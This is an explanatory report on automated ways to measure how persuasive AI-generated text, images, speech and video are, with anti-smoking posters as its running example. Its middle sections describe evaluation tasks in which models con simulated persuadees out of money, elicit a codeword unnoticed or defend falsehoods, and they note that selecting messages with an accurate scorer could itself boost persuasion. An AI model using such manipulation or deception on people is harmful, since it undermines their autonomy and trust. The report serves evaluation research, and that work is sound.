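# Automated measurement of persuasiveness in AI-generated images, speech and video

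## What does it mean to measure persuasiveness?

Automated measurement of persuasiveness uses software to estimate how much a message persuades the people who see or hear it. The message may be text, an image, recorded speech or video, all of which AI systems now produce cheaply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*.

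The obvious way to measure persuasiveness is to show people messages and see what changes. Such studies are expensive and slow, and ethics limits what researchers may try on participants, so researchers have developed automated methods. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, counts 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers. Most of them assess only text. Judging how well any of these methods work, on text or other media, requires knowing what they are meant to estimate.

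### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as the process by which a message changes an audience's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Persuasiveness is then how far the message moves the audience in the intended direction. Dementaviciute and colleagues also start from O'Keefe but emphasise the attempt to persuade, so a poster that influences nobody still counts as persuasion. Such a poster has no persuasiveness, which is the quantity this report is concerned with.

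When someone asks an AI system for an anti-smoking poster, the request establishes what the poster is meant to persuade people to do. Measuring persuasiveness therefore doesn't usually require settling whether AI systems have intentions, a long dispute that *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews.

Jones and Bergen also define related terms. Influence is any way of changing what someone believes or does, including coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It can be rational, openly using reasons and evidence, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. A poster showing the true death toll from smoking is rational persuasion, and one showing an invented toll is deception. A poster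 showing a carefully selected true figure could count as either, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp boundary.

A US appeals court blocked graphic warnings on cigarette packs, in part because it saw the proposed images as emotional attempts to "browbeat consumers into quitting". Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015), in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, reply that bad feelings about smoking are useful information about a real danger. A persuasiveness score cannot settle this disagreement, because an honest poster and a dishonest one score the same if they move smokers equally far.

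Persuasiveness also differs from engagement, which is attention measured by clicks, shares or seconds watched. These figures are easy to collect, but a revolting anti-smoking video can be shared widely without persuading anyone to quit. Persuasiveness is also distinct from aesthetic quality. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, compared images that raters agreed were persuasive with images that raters agreed were not, and the unpersuasive ones were slightly more colourful. This is only weak evidence for the distinction, because colour intensity is a small part of what makes a picture attractive.

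Believability is closer to persuasiveness but still separate, because a smoker can believe a warning about lung disease and keep smoking. Evans and colleagues asked smokers whether they thought each warning was true, and used different questions to ask about their wish to quit. The researchers had expected extra text about the harm in every cigarette to make the warnings more credible, but it made them less credible.

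### Three outcomes

Suppose a health department has a poster, a recorded voice message and a thirty-second video, all meant to persuade people to stop smoking. It wants to know which works best, and it could measure three different things.

A study of anti-smoking messages could ask smokers to rate how convincing each message is and how much it makes them want to quit. Their ratings measure perceived persuasiveness. This takes a minute or two per person and works the same way for images, speech and video. But the ratings are people's opinions of the message, and people may be poor judges of how it affects them.

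A study could instead ask smokers how dangerous they think cigarettes are and how much they want to stop. If smokers who heard the voice message answer differently from comparable smokers who did not, the difference is attitude change. Stated intentions to quit also belong in this category, since the person has so far only said they will quit.

The department could instead measure whether people stop smoking. Measures of behaviour include quit attempts, cigarettes per day and the level of cotinine in saliva, a trace of nicotine that can be tested without relying on self-reports. Behaviour is what the department cares about, but it is hard to measure because so few people take the action being measured. For example, Evans and colleagues printed the number of a telephone quitline on some of their packs, and no participants called it.

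An image can make people think about doing something more often, with little effect on what they do. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 357 daily smokers, none of whom were ready to quit, to receive different cigarette packs for three months. Some packs carried photographs of subjects such as gangrene and throat cancer. Smokers with those packs came to think about quitting more often than smokers with ordinary US packs, by 0.55 standard deviations, a sizeable effect. But at the end, 5.5% of them had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 4.7% of the others, and daily consumption hardly differed.

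This is weak evidence that the graphic packs changed minds but not habits, because those percentages come to only about five or six quitters in each group. The odds ratio (the odds of quitting with the graphic pack divided by the odds with the ordinary one, so that 1 means no difference) was 1.1, with a range of uncertainty from 0.32 to 3.79. The data are therefore consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

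*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) did find an effect on behaviour. After four weeks, 5.7% of smokers with pictorial warnings had been off cigarettes for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of those with text-only warnings (odds ratio 1.53). This odds ratio is well within the range from Strong and colleagues, so the two trials do not contradict each other. A follow-up on the reasons for the effect, *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2018), restates that pictures led to more quit attempts than text.

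*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that pictorial warnings outperformed text warnings on 20 of 25 outcomes, including perceived effectiveness and intention to quit. It still called for trials that measure smoking itself. Effects on different outcomes often go in the same direction, but the size of one is a poor guide to the size of another.

### The randomised experiment

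Questioning smokers only before and after they see the poster can overstate its effect, because they might have cut down anyway. In the trial by Strong and colleagues, smokers with the graphic packs cut down by 2.2 cigarettes a day over the three months, while smokers with ordinary packs cut down by 2.0. Anyone comparing only the before and after figures for the graphic packs would have attributed the whole fall to the photographs, although smokers without them cut down almost as much.

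A randomised experiment deals with this by using a control group. Suppose the health department recruits 400 smokers, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to see either the anti-smoking poster or a poster about recycling. Everyone then answers the same question, "How much do you want to quit?", on a scale from 1 to 7.

- Control mean (recycling poster, 200 people): 3.4
- Treated mean (anti-smoking poster, 200 people): 3.8
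- Difference: 0.4 points

The difference is the estimate of attitude change. Chance would produce some difference even if the poster had no effect, and the standard error measures how large that difference tends to be. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1.6, meaning that they typically lie about that far from their mean, the standard error of the difference is √(1.6²/200 + 1.6²/200) = 0.16. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.09 to 0.71. The interval excludes zero, so the department has fair evidence that the poster changed attitudes, but the change could be small or moderate. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (0.4/1.6 = 0.25) to compare results from different scales.

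With 50 people per group instead of 200, the interval around the same 0.4 would run from −0.23 to 1.03, and the department would have learned very little.

Ranking the three items is even harder. If the poster shifts answers by 0.4 and the video by 0.5, the department needs about 2,000 smokers for each to distinguish the 0.1 difference from noise. The case for automated scoring is largely that AI systems can produce thousands of posters in an afternoon, and nobody is going to recruit 2,000 smokers to test each one.

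The experiment remains the reference point because chance alone decides who sees which poster. The two groups therefore differ on average in nothing else, and the gap between them is an effect of the message. Software only predicts what an experiment would find, so somebody has to run the experiment on at least some items to learn whether the predictions are accurate.

An experiment answers a narrow question about how a message affects a particular audience, on a particular outcome, after a particular length of time. Evans and colleagues note that someone who smokes a pack a day may see the cigarette warning 600 times in a month, and a single viewing in a laboratory is weak evidence about the effect of repeated exposure. Dementaviciute and colleagues write that persuasiveness has no gold standard, which is right if it means that no single number is good for every setting. For a stated audience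 and outcome, a well-run experiment is the closest the field has to a gold standard.

### Automated evaluators and the statistics for checking them

An automated evaluator is any software that scores an output without asking people each time. A trained scorer is a model fitted to human ratings or behaviour so that it can predict the result for a new item. A model judge is a general-purpose AI model prompted to rate an item or to pick the more persuasive of two. A simulated persuadee is an AI model that plays a member of the audience, such as a 40-year-old smoker who does not want to quit. The score is how far its stated position shifts after the message.

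Automated methods estimate different outcomes. A trained scorer predicts whichever outcome its training data recorded, while a model judge estimates perceived persuasiveness and a simulated persuadee estimates attitude change.

Researchers most often use rank correlation to compare a score with results from people. It measures how similarly two measures order the same items, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If an experiment ranks five posters 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and software ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four posters are one place off. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Only the order counts, so software that scores every poster far too high can still reach 1 if it puts them in the right order.

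Rank correlations are unreliable in small samples. Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error at about 0.27 for fifteen items when there is no true relation, so a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. Noise in the measures also limits how high the correlation can be. If repeated human ratings correlate with each other at only 0.5, and repeated software scores at 0.9, the ratings and scores can be expected to correlate at no more than √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67, however good the software is.

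Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same item the same rating, beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. For example, two raters who each called 80% of posters persuasive at random would agree on about 68% of them. If two raters with those same rates agree on 84%, their kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Researchers also use kappa to compare software's ratings with people's. In one check by Dementaviciute and colleagues, a model judge matched 77% of human verdicts, for a kappa of 0.62.

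Some evaluators give only a yes or a no. Imagine 100 posters, of which people find 30 persuasive:

| | People: persuasive | People: not persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Software: persuasive | 28 | 32 |
| Software: not persuasive | 2 | 38 |

Recall is the share of persuasive posters that the software finds, here 28 of 30, or 93%. Precision is the share of posters the software labels persuasive that people also judge persuasive, here 28 of 60, or 47%. Software can reach perfect recall by labelling every poster persuasive, so high recall alone doesn't show that it can tell which posters are persuasive.

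Plain accuracy is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If people found 90 of 100 posters persuasive, a program that always answered yes would be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on persuasive and unpersuasive items, so the same program would score 50%, no better than random guessing. For the posters in the table, balanced accuracy is the average of 93% and 54%, or about 74%.

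### The elaboration likelihood model

Many designers of software that scores pictures or films decide what to look for using the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. In this model, a message can change someone's mind by two routes. On the central route, people think carefully about the content. For example, a smoker reads the cancer figure on a poster, wonders where it comes from and weighs it. This careful thinking is called "elaboration", and its likelihood depends on the person and the moment. On the peripheral route, people go by surface cues, such as a white coat, a hospital logo or a general sense of disgust. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the peripheral route as the default, because it takes less effort.

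The elaboration likelihood model describes how an audience processes a message, but designers of scoring software have to turn it into a list of features in the message. These features don't correspond neatly to the model's two routes, central and peripheral. Gong and colleagues classify the number of supporting reasons in a text as an appeal to reason, which they link to the central route, but they note that people with little stake in the topic may treat length as a sign of strength. Park and Kim, who measure colour, layout and the objects in an image, accept that each of their factors can work by either route.

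Pictures may persuade by prompting people to think about an argument, as well as by acting as surface cues. Evans and colleagues gave smokers four weeks of their own brand of cigarettes in packs with either text warnings or text plus graphic images. The images made people feel worse about smoking. Those who felt worse also read the warnings more closely, found them more credible, saw smoking as riskier and were more inclined to quit, which suggests that their emotional response prompted them to think about the warnings. However, the researchers randomised only the type of pack, and inferred the steps between seeing the pack and wanting to quit from a statistical model. The graphic warnings also covered about half of the front and back of the pack, while the text-only warnings were on the side, so size may explain some of the extra reading.

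The route matters for measurement because opinions formed by careful thought last longer and predict behaviour better, according to earlier research that Evans and colleagues cite. Two videos could change attitudes to smoking equally in the first five minutes, but very different numbers of viewers might have quit a month later.

Some designers try to cover both routes. In *CogenPVG* (2026), a system in which several AI agents produce persuasive videos, the critic agents apply criteria from a model of critical thinking for the central route and criteria about ease of processing and emotional pull for the peripheral one. Such a checklist can establish that a video contains an argument, but not that viewers followed it. Human ratings do not reliably show that either. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected 9,702 pairwise judgements of debates among 22 human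 and AI debaters. The nine AI configurations ranked highest for rated persuasiveness but dropped substantially when formal rules of argument determined the winner. A scorer fitted to those ratings would learn to reward what the raters liked, whether or not the arguments were sound.

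## Why has automated measurement concentrated on text?

A health department looking for software to score its anti-smoking material would find many tools for leaflets but few for posters, voice messages or videos. Most published methods come from research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, whose output was text. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review that counts 30 automated methods, covers their designs, their limitations and how researchers checked them against people, but its abstract doesn't distinguish text from other media. The formats its lead author's team describes elsewhere are all written: a model writes a single persuasive text, converses with a simulated persuadee, or argues in a debate among several models.

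Dementaviciute and colleagues also ran nine published methods on the same fifteen language models, so readers can see how text scoring works and how far its results hold across methods.

### How the text methods produce a score

| Method | What the tested model has to do | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | A trained scorer compares the rewrite with the original |
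| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two debate arguments | A model judge compares the result with a reference text |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | A model judge rates the attempt from 1 to 5 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The persuadee's stated support, before and after |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | The persuadee's stated intentions, before and after |
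| False Claim | Argue for a factual falsehood | The persuadee's answer to a question |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The final answers of the other two debaters |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee into donating money | The number of dollars the persuadee gives |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | A rule detects the word, and a model judge checks that the persuadee missed it |

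No people take part in any of these tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o for methods that needed a judge and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini for those that needed a persuadee. Neither was among the fifteen models tested, so no model judged or persuaded itself.

Rewrite Text relies on a trained scorer. Annotators compared original texts with their rewrites and marked which was more persuasive and by how much. Researchers then trained a small language model to predict those judgements. Each model being tested rewrites 230 texts, and the scorer compares each rewrite with its original twice, once in each order, because the order can sway a comparison. The score is the average, and a positive score favours the rewrite. It estimates perceived persuasiveness. The scorer may also have learned the annotators' biases, because the length of a text partly predicts how they judged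 it. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the effect of length, the ranking of the models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.93).

Rationale uses a model judge. The tested model receives a debate topic and two arguments on the same side, and writes a case for recommending one of them. The judge compares this text with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier for the same argument, again in both orders. A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half, so an average of 0.5 over 100 pairs of arguments means the model writes about as persuasively as GPT-4. The older judge from the original study agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o, so a model judge's scores depend partly on which model is used.

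A judge can also give a high rating to an attempt that fails to persuade. In Benign Request, the persuadee can accept or reject the request, but the score is the judge's opinion of the attempt and doesn't include that decision.

Subjective Opinion measures a simulated change of stance in GPT-4.1-mini, which plays the persuadee. The persuadee rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5, exchanges seven messages with the tested model and then rates the claim again. The score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction. If support rises from 2 to 4, the persuadee has moved two of a possible three points, which gives 0.67. A rise from 4 to 5 gives 1, because only one point was possible.

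How easily a simulated persuadee gives way depends heavily on its instructions. In Benign Request, GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist. In Reduce Meat, the ranking of the fifteen models as persuaders depended on whether the simulated persona was easy or hard to persuade, and the two rankings were somewhat opposed (a rank correlation of −0.30).

MakeMePay measures donations instead of stated opinions. The tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another language model, which starts with an imaginary $100. They exchange messages for up to ten turns, and the target can donate by writing a payment tag, which a simple program detects. If the target mentions an amount but forgets the tag, another model reads the amount from the conversation. The score is the average donation over 250 conversations, so a model scores 50 whether it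 takes $100 from half of its targets or $50 from each. This method depends less on a judge's taste, but the payment is still text that a language model produced, with no real money involved.

### PersuasionBench: persuasion inferred from likes

A different approach uses outcomes from real audiences. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuasionBench, a benchmark built from tweets by company accounts. Companies often post nearly the same message twice with different wording, so the researchers collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets that came from the same account within 45 days, had similar meanings and received clearly different numbers of likes.

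Suppose a health department tweets a link to its quitline twice in one month, and one version gets 40 likes while the other gets 400. The sender, followers and offer are the same, so the difference might come from the wording, although likes measure engagement rather than persuasion. Singh and colleagues call this kind of comparison a natural experiment. It is weaker than a randomised experiment because nobody assigned followers at random to see one version. The more popular tweet may have gone out on a better day, or a celebrity may have shared it.

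One of the benchmark's tests asks a model which tweet of a pair did better. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 57%, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such data scored 79%. The gap suggests that the pairs contain a pattern that a model can learn but that general language ability doesn't provide. However, the pattern concerns what earns likes for company tweets, and may not help a model judge a leaflet about lung cancer.

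To score newly written tweets, which have no likes yet, Singh and colleagues trained another model, called the Oracle, as a judge. The Oracle compares tweets two at a time, and the researchers use the results to rank the models that wrote them, much as chess players are ranked. Their own small model ranked above GPT-4, but the Oracle may be biased toward it, because both started from the same base model and learned from largely the same tweets. The researchers report that the rankings held up fairly well across other tasks, including a comparison with human reactions to AI-written captions.

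PersuasionBench also contains images, and in about 40,000 pairs the task is to improve a post by changing only its picture. Instead of the pictures, Singh and colleagues gave the models captions and keywords written by another AI system, so even the visual part of the benchmark tested models on text. A caption such as "a man smoking on a balcony" would fit both a glamorous portrait and a picture of a sick man, so a model given only the caption cannot distinguish the picture that would make a smoker want to quit.

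### Anthropic's 2024 study

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early attempt to compare model scores with changes in people's opinions. It covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as rules for AI companions, with a supporting and an opposing claim on each. People and several versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote arguments of about 250 words. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, changed ratings about as much as the human-written ones.

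Each argument's score was the average change in attitude among three readers, with no control group for the same claim. Anthropic did include a control in which arguments disputed undeniable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions hardly moved. But this cannot rule out the possibility, which Anthropic itself raises, that readers reported changes on other topics, such as AI companions, to seem open-minded.

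Anthropic then tried the same thing with models instead of people, using them to produce the arguments and report the shifts in view. The scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments, may agree with whatever they have just read, or may have lacked the social understanding that the task needs. It tested none of these explanations and published no correlation coefficient.

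Another possible reason is noise in the human scores. Most participants moved by one point or not at all, and an average over three such people is a rough guide to an argument's strength.

Later evidence is more favourable to models, at least on an easier task. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) used online debates with recorded votes and found that language models were on par with people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that combining several models' predictions did better than people. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because recognising a strong argument is different from simulating how far a reader's mind will change. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe the same division in the review's findings, where agreement with people is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.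 Anthropic's result is therefore best read as applying to simulated opinion change with early 2024 models.

*Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes selecting the strongest messages as a crucial part of automated persuasion. Anyone with an accurate scorer could use it to persuade as well as to measure, by generating thousands of messages and sending only the best.

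### Reasons for the focus on text

The focus on text is well documented. *PVP* (2025), which introduces a dataset of persuasive images, notes that existing text datasets emphasise language and leave out visual elements, even though advertising and health campaigns depend on them. Gong and colleagues tested their text scorer only on English argumentative writing and left its use on speech and mixed media as an open question. The reasons for the focus are less certain. Several explanations fit the evidence, but they are mostly inferences from the resources available to researchers.

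One reason is that existing text datasets already included outcomes. The entries in the review team's list of datasets and code, the LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources*, are text collections and text games. They include 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children, 833 political debates with 4,871 votes, and 2,700 pairs of texts that annotators compared for persuasiveness. Researchers can use such data to train a scorer without running a new experiment.

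These outcomes also have faults. On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion and award a badge called a delta to anyone who changes it. *Change My View?* (2026) uses deltas to study which strategies work, but describes them as a coarse measure because they miss partial, private and delayed changes of mind. People also join the forum because they are open to persuasion, so the results may not apply to people who aren't, such as smokers who avoid every conversation about quitting.

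*Resources for Persuasion Research*, an online catalogue, lists advertising datasets that combine text with images, as well as records of where people look, so a lack of images cannot explain the focus on text. The explanation would have to be that fewer images than texts came with a record of whose minds they changed. This is plausible, but none of the sources here includes a count.

Cost is another likely reason. Seven of the nine methods need a simulated persuadee, and Dementaviciute and colleagues say they chose a cheaper model for that role because it has to run on every item. A paragraph of argument is ordinary input for a language model, while a video contains far more data. Until models could process images and sound, researchers had no inexpensive way to simulate an audience for a poster or a voice message. Models that read images are now common, and some researchers already use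 them as simulated persuadees, so cost is a weaker reason than it was.

Text is also easy to vary. In a 1978 experiment that Singh and colleagues retell, someone asked to use a photocopier ahead of other people. With a plain request, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I need to make copies", which is no real reason, 93% agreed. The two requests mean nearly the same thing, so the difference probably comes from the wording. It is much harder to change only one thing in a photograph. Replacing the smoker on a poster with an older man may also change the lighting, the expression and how ill he looks, so it is unclear which change persuaded the audience.

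Text's advantage is a matter of degree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes experiments that change one feature of a text, such as whether an argument opens with a concession, while keeping the text coherent and logical. It adds that researchers rarely study such features at scale because AI-generated text is hard to control this precisely.

The simplest explanation is that the systems being tested produced text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a field that had formed around language models, and Anthropic's study compared models that answered in writing. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o's voice was an early exception. Many automated methods also copy the tasks and outcomes of human studies, which had focused on text. That focus continues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which tested written conversations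 with a median length of 14 minutes and lists audio and video as topics for future research.

### How far the text methods agree

Text scoring doesn't seem settled enough for researchers to adapt one method to images with confidence. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the fifteen models by each of the nine methods, and seven models came first on at least one. Excluding Mislead Debate, which gave unstable results, the average rank correlation between two methods was 0.25. The two most similar methods had a correlation of 0.73.

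Measurement noise explains little of this low agreement. Each of the eight remaining methods gave similar rankings from the two halves of its items, and correcting for the noise that was left raised the average agreement only to 0.29. The choice of models is a larger source of uncertainty. The confidence interval for other sets of models runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the true agreement could be anywhere from absent to moderate, but is unlikely to be strong.

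The limited agreement between methods came mostly from weak models, which nearly every method ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers. It was 0.00 among the other five, which they class as frontier models and accessed through the providers' online services. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matters because frontier models are the ones regulators worry about.

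Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most capable models in the set, refused to play MakeMeSay at all. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. When they left out refusals and empty answers, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

This understates the problem, because a model can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. When it did argue for the falsehood, it persuaded the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Its overall score was low because it usually declined to lie. That is good news about its safeguards, but the score is weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

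Agreement between methods seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the kind of scorer. The five methods that ask for honest persuasion agreed with one another at 0.56. The three that require manipulation hardly agreed with any method, including each other (0.03). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five honest tasks and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. Grouping the methods by how they score, for instance by judge or by persuadee, did not separate them this way. The researchers found this pattern among eight methods after trying eighteen ways of grouping them. It was not statistically significant once they allowed for the number of groupings tried.

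Even the agreement among honest tasks may reflect general capability rather than persuasiveness. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Its correlation with Reduce Meat's ranking was 0.56, but this fell to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for general capability. Some overlap is expected, since more capable models are probably more persuasive.

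The comparison has two limits for anyone scoring posters. It ranks models by their average scores over many texts and does not test whether the methods would agree on which of two leaflets is better. They might agree more or less on that than on the ranking of models. The researchers also changed the original methods to make them comparable, so the results apply to the adapted versions.

### What developers and regulators do now

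Developers test persuasion before releasing models, but the best-known tests use written text. OpenAI created MakeMePay and MakeMeSay and runs them on models before and after their final safety training. Testing the earlier version avoids much of the refusal problem because it shows what the model can do, not only what it will do after that training. Academic researchers usually have access only to the later version.

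OpenAI's latest risk ratings, for GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026), seem to give persuasion little place. The thresholds that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the automation of AI research. This is only weak evidence about what OpenAI measures, because a company can test persuasion without rating it. But the ratings give outsiders no number for how persuasive the model's writing is, let alone its images or voice.

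In Europe the obligation is broader and less specific. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, the EU's code of practice singles out four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code have to write scenarios for how each risk could arise. A company could write one about a cloned voice or a fabricated news video as easily as one about a chatbot, but this would not require it to measure how persuasive the voice or video is. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the mention of harmful manipulation but complained that the framing "remains too vague" to capture the risks to elections.

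Vague wording lets companies choose their tests, and text methods disagree so much that this choice can determine the result. For example, a company could report a model's low score on MakeMePay even if the model is very good at changing political opinions. Dementaviciute and colleagues want regulators to ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. If the model also produces images and speech, regulators would also need to ask which types of output the company tested.

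### Copying the methods to other media

Some parts of a text method carry over to images, speech and video more easily than others. The rule in MakeMePay needs no change, because a payment tag means the same thing whether the persuadee has read a letter or heard a voice, but the persuadee must be a model that can see or hear. A trained scorer such as the one in Rewrite Text needs new human judgements of posters or recordings, because it has learned only from sentences. Scoring a written description of a poster would avoid the need for new judgements, but the score would not reflect anything the description leaves out.

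It is harder to tell whether the adapted method works. Suppose a team adapts Subjective Opinion to posters and finds that its ranking of AI models correlates at only 0.3 with the ranking from the original text version. Writing and making posters might be different skills. But two text methods already disagree by about that much, so the team would learn little unless it had changed only the medium and kept the claim, audience, instructions and scale the same. For the same reason, agreement with an existing text method is a poor test of a new image method.

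Refusals would also need to be counted separately. An image generator that refuses to draw a gangrenous foot scores zero for that poster under the rule Dementaviciute and colleagues used, so the department might conclude that the generator makes weak anti-smoking posters. A separate count would show that it makes good posters but refuses to draw gore, and the department could then decide whether it needs gory images.

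For images, the counterpart of general capability is probably technical quality. A newer generator will tend to draw better hands and sharper lettering, and a scorer that rewards polish will rank it higher whether or not its posters make anyone want to quit. Researchers can rate the same images for quality and see how much of the persuasiveness ranking remains after controlling for quality, much as Dementaviciute and colleagues did for capability.

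## How persuasive are AI images, speech and video when tested on people?

Many experiments on images, speech and video change several things at once, which makes it hard to say what did the persuading.

The most careful comparison of video with text used human-made footage, before realistic AI video was easy to produce. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 7,609 Americans, one using 48 political adverts and the other using 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each item, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received no information. The transcript included every spoken word and described the key visuals (Hendrix, 2021, *Researchers: Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive*). Viewers and readers therefore received nearly the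 same content, so any difference between them probably comes from the medium.

### Believing a video and being persuaded by it

*Is watching believing?*, an account of the study from MIT, reports that people were modestly more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. Video also changed attitudes and intended behaviour more than text did, but this advantage was only a third as large as the one for belief.

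Video had only a small advantage over text, but text did not persuade people much either. Compared with no message, video moved people roughly twice as far as text did. Software that scores videos would have to detect differences this small, and it would exaggerate them if its designers had trained it on how real a video seems.

Participants also had to look at whatever the researchers showed them. Someone scrolling on a phone might stop for a video but skip the text. Video would then persuade more people in total, even if it persuaded each viewer only slightly more. A persuasiveness score for a single viewing doesn't measure whether people would stop to look.

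Video's advantage in believability may not extend to fabricated footage. Barari, Lucas and Munger presented invented political scandals as audio recordings, text headlines and deepfakes (videos that AI has created or altered to show someone saying or doing something they never did). According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample, but audio and headlines did just as well. The deepfakes also lowered people's opinion of the politician about as much as other fake news and traditional attack adverts did. One possible reason for the difference from Wittenberg and colleagues is that a faked video can have visible flaws, which a faked headline can't.

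Evidence on health advice is more relevant to an anti-smoking campaign. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a randomised trial of online obesity-prevention advice for Dutch adults. People who received the video version had a lower body mass index and consumed less energy than a control group, while those who received the text version differed only in consuming less energy. The researchers concluded that video worked better, and they mention a similar result for a quit-smoking programme. But comparing each version with a control group doesn't establish this, because video can have a statistically significant effect and text a non-significant one even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

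### AI voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early large test of AI speech. Over 3,800 people took part, all in US states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid affecting a tight election. Some listened to an audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or made by a human, and others had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o or another person. The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips at shifting hypothetical party preferences, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. A week later, almost no effect remained (0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips).

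The ratios compare AI with humans, so they don't measure how persuasive either was. We also can't tell from them whether speech persuades better than text. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from GPT-4o's voice as low and from its text as medium, but it tested the text differently, by comparing GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with professionally written articles on selected political topics. The ratings could therefore differ because of the tests rather than the medium.

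These results are also old. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported four experiments that randomly matched people with an AI or a human persuader. AI voices may have improved as much as AI text, but these experiments can't show that because they tested only typed conversations. It is also unclear whether the effects of speech fade unusually fast. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o's text conversations kept 36% to 42% of their effect after a month. However, those conversations were about single political issues, and people may change their minds about an issue more easily than about which party they prefer.

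*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI voice can change opinions even when it is not told to persuade. The researchers recruited 616 people in the UK and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of two opposing positions or gave it none. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI, which helps separate the model's influence from the effect of just thinking about the question.

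Both assigned positions moved people in the expected direction, but the pro-feminist one moved them further. The model with no assigned position also shifted opinions towards feminism. Frantzi and colleagues think this reflects a leaning the model already had.

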